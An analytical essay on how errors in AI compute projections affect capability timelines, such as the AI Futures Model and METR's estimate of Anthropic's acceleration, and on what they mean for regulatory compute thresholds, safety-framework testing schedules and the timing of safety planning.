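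Patel and Han (2026) directly tested where past software gains came from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they trained small models with each year's public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these gains equal about 1.9-fold a year, well below the usual estimates, though the test covered only the first stage of training and runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

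Patel and Han think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible. Such work is less useful if the larger runs never happen. Improvements in data may depend less on scale, and Patel and Han cite a suggestion that automated researchers could find them by trial and error. A shortage of compute would therefore slow some kinds of software progress more than others, so both columns of the opening table are extreme cases.

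### One year out of five in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project expects compute growth to slow as developers reach limits on chips, energy and investment. Its December 2025 model assumed slower growth than the model behind AI 2027, so comparing the two can show how much this assumption affects the timeline.

The milestone in the comparison is a "superhuman coder", an AI that far outperforms a leading company's whole programming staff. With median settings, the older model put it in January 2027 and the newer one in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

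| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Slower growth in the leading developer's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Software progress now depends on experimental compute | 1 year |
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| Other settings, mostly for how time horizons grow | 1 year |

The compute and staffing forecasts together moved the date by a year. The model's assumptions about what compute is used for moved it by another year, and would have done so even with a perfect projection of chip supply.

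The model's assumptions about time horizons make a larger difference. The authors prefer a curve on which each doubling is easier than the last. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, found that switching to a plain exponential trend moved the date for an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff, from 2029 to 2034. But if horizons doubled every four months, as they had recently, the plain exponential gave 2030.

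Kokotajlo was also unsure which time horizon the milestone requires, and asked whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter one, or about ten doublings. Those doublings would take about six years at seven months each, or three years at 3.5 months each. Few plausible errors in a compute projection would move the date that far.

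In its 2026 update, the group treated these two uncertainties as the main weaknesses of its time horizon method and added other ways of setting the requirement. One author noted that the model's inputs were rough and that nobody had updated them since the previous December. The author had since come to expect more spending on AI. If that expectation is right, the model's compute path is probably too low. But the whole revision of compute and staffing moved the forecast by only about a year, so correcting part of it should move the forecast by months.

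Tying the requirement to past progress also makes the forecast somewhat less sensitive to errors in the software estimate. If software has improved faster than a forecaster thinks, then past progress took more effective compute than they think, and the milestone will too. The faster growth and the higher requirement largely cancel. The software estimate still affects the share of progress due to compute, and therefore how much a compute slowdown matters. If compute grows 4-fold a year and software improves 3-fold, compute accounts for 56% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, so halving compute growth directly slows progress by 28%. If software improves tenfold a year, the share is 38% and the slowdown is 19%.

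### Anthropic's models improved twice as fast

In November 2026, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of it.

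If each point on a capability index takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, doubling the pace of progress in the opening example means raising growth in effective compute from 12-fold to 144-fold a year. With training compute still growing 4-fold a year, software would have to improve 36-fold. The milestone would then be 1.4 years away, and halving compute growth would delay it by less than three months if software were unaffected. An analyst who forecast chip supply perfectly but missed the faster pace would have predicted the milestone more than a year too late.

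The estimate of a twofold speedup is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

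The role of compute in software progress is also in dispute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. In this model, AI must multiply research labour by 3.5 to double the rate of progress if R&D compute is fixed, but if compute grows in step with labour, both need only double.

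Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this, because faster researchers need more compute to test their ideas. In that case, labour provides 55% of the joint gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. That fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

Developers also use compute for experiments and, as Denain and Wu note, for synthetic data and models they never release, so a finding about training compute does not settle this question. A projection of the largest training run could be exactly right and still omit the compute that speeds up software progress.

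Anthropic may instead have sped up because it adopted a known method later than its main rival. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company had one such jump, and nobody credited AI research assistants with OpenAI's. On this reading, Anthropic's faster pace is not evidence that software can keep accelerating without more compute.

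### What OpenAI's pretraining record adds

Later that month, OpenAI's chief scientist published a measure of the company's progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure, log-perplexity or "loss", is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text. Lower loss means better predictions.

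In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The supply of chips cannot explain this sudden change, since the world's AI compute grew only about 2.6-fold over the year. Under standard scaling laws, steady growth in compute should also lower loss by a little less each year.

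But OpenAI might have started using compute it already had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI fixed a long-standing problem with scaling up pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then trained larger models with compute it had not been able to use well before.

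If that is right, the recent rate is mostly a one-time catch-up. Loss has fallen by about 0.045 a year on average since 2022, which is twice the earlier rate rather than seven times it. Extending the recent rate would then be the same mistake as extending the 2023 surge in chip sales.

The published data don't show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from software. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much came from larger training runs. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, so part of the chart's shape could be an artefact of the small sample.

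Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer points out that loss leaves out everything a model gains from RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two capability indexes did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

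### When the compute error dominates

For a milestone one or two years away, the compute supply projection is seldom the largest source of error. Suppliers have already planned most of the chips, and a moderate error in their number moves the forecast date by weeks or months. In the opening example, a tenfold error in the compute the milestone requires moves the date by 11 months, and forecasters disagree about such requirements by much more than a factor of ten.

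If software progress depends on experiments, compute matters most for milestones several years after compute growth slows. In that case, if growth halves, each year of progress on the old trend takes two years. A forecaster who predicts a milestone for 2036 but overlooks a halving of growth in 2030 will be six years too early. That error is as large as the gap between the one-month and 100-year requirements at the slower doubling time.

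Slower compute growth also delays a timeline more than faster growth shortens it. If software follows compute, halving the growth rate of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, adds 2.8 years to the opening example, while doubling it removes only 1.4. Equal uncertainty in both directions therefore extends the late end of a timeline more than the early end. A forecast that uses a single central path for compute does not show this asymmetry, even if the path is a good guess.

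An error in the estimate of the world's compute stock matters only to the extent that it changes how much compute the leading developers have. A company with an eighth of the stock can double its share three times before it holds everything. Each doubling is worth three to six months in the example, so three doublings could make up for a world shortfall worth nine to eighteen months. The company could do this only once, and its rivals would have less compute as a result.

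The effect of a compute error depends on whether AI researchers can keep improving software on a fixed stock of chips, which is disputed. If they can, as in 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations, even a severe slowdown in chip supply might delay the later milestones only briefly. If they cannot, the long-range compute projection is among the most important numbers in the forecast, and it also has the weakest track record.

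## How should safety planners use projections that may be wrong either way?

Governments and AI companies have already written compute figures into laws and safety policies, so planners have to rely on projections before anyone knows how accurate they are. Planners can still choose rules and dates that do less harm if compute grows faster or slower than expected.

### Where plans depend on compute

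Anyone who sets a compute threshold for regulating AI models is implicitly forecasting how many models will cross it, and so how much work regulators will have. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and RL towards it. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

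Developers have used compute to decide when to test their models again. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's 2024 policy after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework after a sixfold one. All three companies have since revised these documents, but the rules still illustrate how faster progress increases the testing workload. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a fourfold rule requires tests about every seven months. If it grows 144-fold, the rate that Anthropic's recent acceleration would imply in the earlier example, the rule requires tests every three to four months, so a team with enough staff for two rounds a year would face nearly four.

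More staff would solve only part of government evaluators' problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that their testing has limited value if they cannot verify that a model is safe and the company does not have to listen to them.

Proposals to monitor or cap compute depend even more on projections, because they assume that dangerous models will need so many chips that inspectors can find them.

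### Two forecasts of how many models will cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed several thresholds by the end of 2028. They took 10²⁵ from the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ from the US AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration moved to drop within weeks. Their method has four steps:

1. Total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, which gets three quarters of the weight, and 6.3-fold, the historical growth in total training compute.
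2. Developers use 40% of it to train models they release, falling to 30% from 2027.
3. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of that training compute. Models within a factor of ten of the largest take about 90%, and the next tenfold band takes about 9%.
4. The simulation draws models of random sizes from each band until it has used up the band's compute. The researchers ran it 1,000 times.

Kumar and Manning seem to have misread Dean's 3.4, which is the growth rate for the leading company's compute. They treat the 1.5-fold growth in that company's share as growth in the share of the world's stock that goes to AI work, so they apply one company's growth rate to the whole industry. If 3.4 is replaced with 2.25, Dean's growth rate for the world's stock, the same weighting gives growth of 3.3-fold a year.

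Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. It projects the size of that run by multiplying investment, price-performance and training time. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and needs a $200 billion cluster by 2030. The paper then projects how many notable models developers will release each year and how many will be within a factor of ten of the largest. Finally, it draws that number of models from the historical distribution of sizes.

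| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, median | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | n/a |
| Kumar and Manning, 90% interval | 3–11 | 12–38 | 27–81 | 45–148 | n/a |
| Epoch AI, median scenario | 10 | about 30 | 80 | n/a | 235 |
| Epoch AI, conservative to aggressive scenario | n/a | 10–80 | n/a | n/a | 61–528 |

The two forecasts are less independent than they look, because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models. That database leaves out many smaller models, so the forecasts will increasingly undercount the models above a fixed threshold as the frontier moves further past it.

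### The count so far

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. This was in line with Kumar and Manning's median projection, which rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025.

The higher threshold is harder to check. Epoch AI had estimates above 10²⁶ for only two models, Grok-3 (4.6×10²⁶) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5×10²⁶). Several other leading models had no estimate at all. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. It listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10²⁵, close enough to 10²⁶ that the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

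Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra have since passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and other models may have done so without any public estimate. But the forecasts of 24 to 30 such models by the end of 2026 now look too high. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

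A shortage of chips doesn't explain this. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could already train more than 20 models the size of GPT-4 each month, and expected another site to be able to train over 225 a month by the end of 2027. The world's compute stock has also grown faster than Dean projected. Anthropic evidently found better uses for its chips than larger training runs.

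### How growth changes the later figures

Kumar and Manning reran their model with different weights on the two growth rates. The next table gives the resulting medians and the growth rates calculated from those weights.

| Growth in AI compute per year | Above 10²⁶ by end of 2026 | Above 10²⁶ by end of 2028 | Above 10²⁷ by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7× | 18 | 64 | 15 |
| 4.1× | 24 | 81 | 27 |
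| 4.4× | 26 | 87 | 30 |
| 4.9× | 31 | 101 | 41 |

Over four years, growth of 4.9-fold a year produces about three times as much compute as growth of 3.7-fold. Yet the count above 10²⁶ rises by less than 60%, while the count above 10²⁷ nearly triples. A simplified version of their model shows why:

new models above the threshold in a year ≈ n × log₁₀(M / T)

M is the largest run, T is the threshold, and n is the number of models in each tenfold band of size. In Kumar and Manning's typical case, every band has about the same number of models. When M grows by some factor, the number of models added is therefore proportional to the logarithm of that factor. Faster growth in M matters most when M is close to T.

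Suppose n is 18 and the largest run in 2025 is 2.5×10²⁶ FLOP, which roughly reproduces their median for that year. If growth is 4.1-fold a year, the formula gives 95 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028 and 34 above 10²⁷, somewhat more than the full model's 81 and 27. If growth falls to 2-fold, it gives 61 and 5. Slower growth would therefore leave a regulator with most of the expected work if its threshold were far below the frontier, but very little if its threshold were near it.

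The number n depends on how concentrated AI development is. If the largest run takes a share s of the year's training compute, n is about 2.8/s, so it is 57 when s is 5% and 6 when s is 50%. This tenfold range matters more than any growth rate in the table. In Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis, the early counts also depended heavily on how many developers train near the frontier, but the 2030 counts hardly did, because 10²⁶ would be an ordinary size for a training run by then.

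If a regulator keeps the threshold T at a tenth of the largest run M, the logarithm in the formula is always 1 and the yearly count stays at n. Kumar and Manning's full model gives a median of 14 to 16 models a year under this rule from 2025 to 2028. With a fixed threshold of 10²⁶, new models rise from 7 in 2025 to 34 in 2028, so an office that spends the same effort on each would need about five times the staff.

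### How a threshold can fail when the supply forecast is right

McCandlish's disclosure implies that most of the Claude models of 2026 would not count as frontier models under SB 53, even though some were among the most capable in the world. Some of the law's duties still apply to a company once it has trained any model above the threshold, as Anthropic may well have done with its largest models.

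Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies at once. The threshold covers only training compute, so neither method counts toward it.

GPT-5 shows how reasoning can make a forecast wrong. Had OpenAI scaled as it had before, GPT-5's pretraining would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Transformer reports an estimate that this would have occupied at least 200,000 of the company's roughly 500,000 GPUs for months. OpenAI could get a better model sooner by adding reasoning, and it used less pretraining compute than it had for GPT-4.5. A forecaster who knew the exact size of OpenAI's fleet could still have badly overestimated the compute used in that run.

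Officials would have to raise the threshold about as fast as the largest training run grows, perhaps fourfold a year, to keep the number of regulated models steady. But as software improves, they would have to lower it to keep covering models of the same ability. Epoch AI's model-count study cites estimates of software progress from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. After three years at those rates, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed between 6×10²⁶ and 1.5×10²⁸ FLOP at the start. Officials who raise the threshold to limit their workload will exempt models more capable than those the law first covered.

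Proposals for monitoring compute have the same problem. One proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that unmonitored clusters may already be close to dangerous. About 18,000 H100s, less than 0.1% of the world's compute stock at the end of 2025, could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at a third of their top 8-bit speed.

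In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish's statement covers most Claude models, not all. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's stronger Fable 5.0 used about 3×10²⁶ FLOP and that software has since improved threefold, so matching it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show that inspectors need to know how much compute the dangerous abilities require with the best current software, and they cannot get that number from a chip forecast.

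Pachocki has proposed limits based on pretraining loss instead. Each company would commit not to cross a shared limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Kaplan also supports shared measures. Loss reflects better software as well as more compute, which avoids one weakness of a FLOP threshold, but it misses gains from RL. Compute is still useful as a first filter because regulators can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. They need another way to cover capable models that fall below the compute threshold.

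### Preparing too late and preparing too early

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the choice of when to act as an evidence dilemma. Officials may entrench ineffective policies if they act too soon, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by requiring companies to disclose evidence that officials can use to write later rules.

The consequences of preparing too early depend on the measure. Evaluators who are ready two years early cost two years of salaries, but they can practise on existing models. A detailed rule written too early may regulate the wrong thing for years, and officials who repeatedly warn of a surge that doesn't come will find it harder to get funding the next time they warn of one. If planners prepare too late, a company may release a dangerous model before anyone can test it properly, and hiring evaluators afterwards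 cannot undo any harm it has done.

Suppose a planner gives a dangerous ability a 20% chance of arriving in each of 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035 and 2040. The median is 2032. Each year that the planning date is too early or too late adds a penalty, and the next table shows the average penalty for each planning date under three assumptions about which error is worse.

| Ready by | A year late costs 3, a year early costs 1 | Both cost 1 | A year late costs 1, a year early costs 3 |
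|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 2030 | **4.6** | 3.8 | 10.6 |
| 2032 | 5.8 | **3.4** | 7.8 |
| 2035 | 10.0 | 4.0 | **6.0** |
| 2040 | 21.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The median is the best date to plan for only when being a year late does as much harm as being a year early. If L is the harm from being a year late and E is the harm from being a year early, the best date is the one by which the probability that the ability has arrived is E / (E + L). When lateness is three times as harmful, this is the 25th percentile, which falls in 2030 here. For a measure that is expensive or hard to reverse, such as a long halt to training, it may be the 75th.

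So one plan can reasonably contain several dates. Planners can train evaluators and collect data in case advanced AI arrives early, draft stricter rules in advance, and bring those rules into force only when there is evidence. Kaufman and colleagues used the same logic when they advised utilities to build smaller plants that could be finished sooner.

The table also shows which compute errors matter to such a planner. If slower chip growth moved the last date from 2040 to 2060, the average arrival date would be four years later, but the best date in the first column would still be 2030. An error that brought the 2030 case forward to 2028 would matter much more. If being late is the worse mistake, planners should put most effort into near-term compute and software, even though the long-range supply forecast is less certain.

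### Working rules from the record

Forecasters should base published intervals on past errors rather than on how unsure they feel about each input. The range between the EIA's high and low scenarios contained only 14% of outcomes. Kumar and Manning found that their 90% intervals contained the actual model counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted their model to data from those same years. In a harder test, Epoch AI used data only up to 2022, and its method missed the number of new models in 2024 by an average of five across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, it missed by 8.5. Planners can use errors like these as a starting point for an interval's width, although both tests ended before developers turned to reasoning models.

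Forecasters should label targets and scenarios as such, and give a probability if they want others to plan around a figure. The semiconductor roadmaps mixed targets with predictions, and for years readers treated the IEA's scenarios as forecasts. Epoch AI calls its range of 61 to 528 models "plausible extremes", so a regulator can't tell from it how likely it is that 300 will need attention.

Safety planners need separate forecasts for the total compute stock, one developer's share of it, and the largest training run. These are easy to confuse, as Kumar and Manning's use of Dean's growth rate shows, and they grow at quite different rates. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that new capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at 4-fold a year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI. The largest known run grew only 1.8-fold between mid-2025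 and autumn 2026. Planners need the stock forecast for a proposal to cap compute, the share forecast for a plan to deal with one leading company, and the largest-run forecast for a training threshold.

The way companies divide their compute should become easier to forecast if they disclose more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

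Planners should write down in advance which events would change the plan. CSET's 2022 warning included no such test, so readers had no agreed point at which to conclude that the slowdown had not come. A planner could decide, for example, to revise the supply forecast if quarterly chip sales grow less than 1.5-fold over a year, or if training runs stop getting longer, which Epoch AI expects around 2027. A planner relying on a legal compute threshold could decide to revisit it if a leading model is trained with too little compute for the law to cover, and Anthropic's disclosure would already have met that condition. Planners should also track the same quantity they are forecasting, because in the fibre bust, someone watching only internet traffic would have missed the fall in orders for cable.

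Finally, forecasts need revision on a fixed schedule, with the old versions kept for grading. A fixed schedule makes it harder to rebuild a forecast around one dramatic year, such as 2023 for chip sales. SB 53, for example, requires a state agency to recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. Old versions are needed because updates can hide past errors. The IEA's yearly updates hid its solar errors until critics went back to earlier editions.
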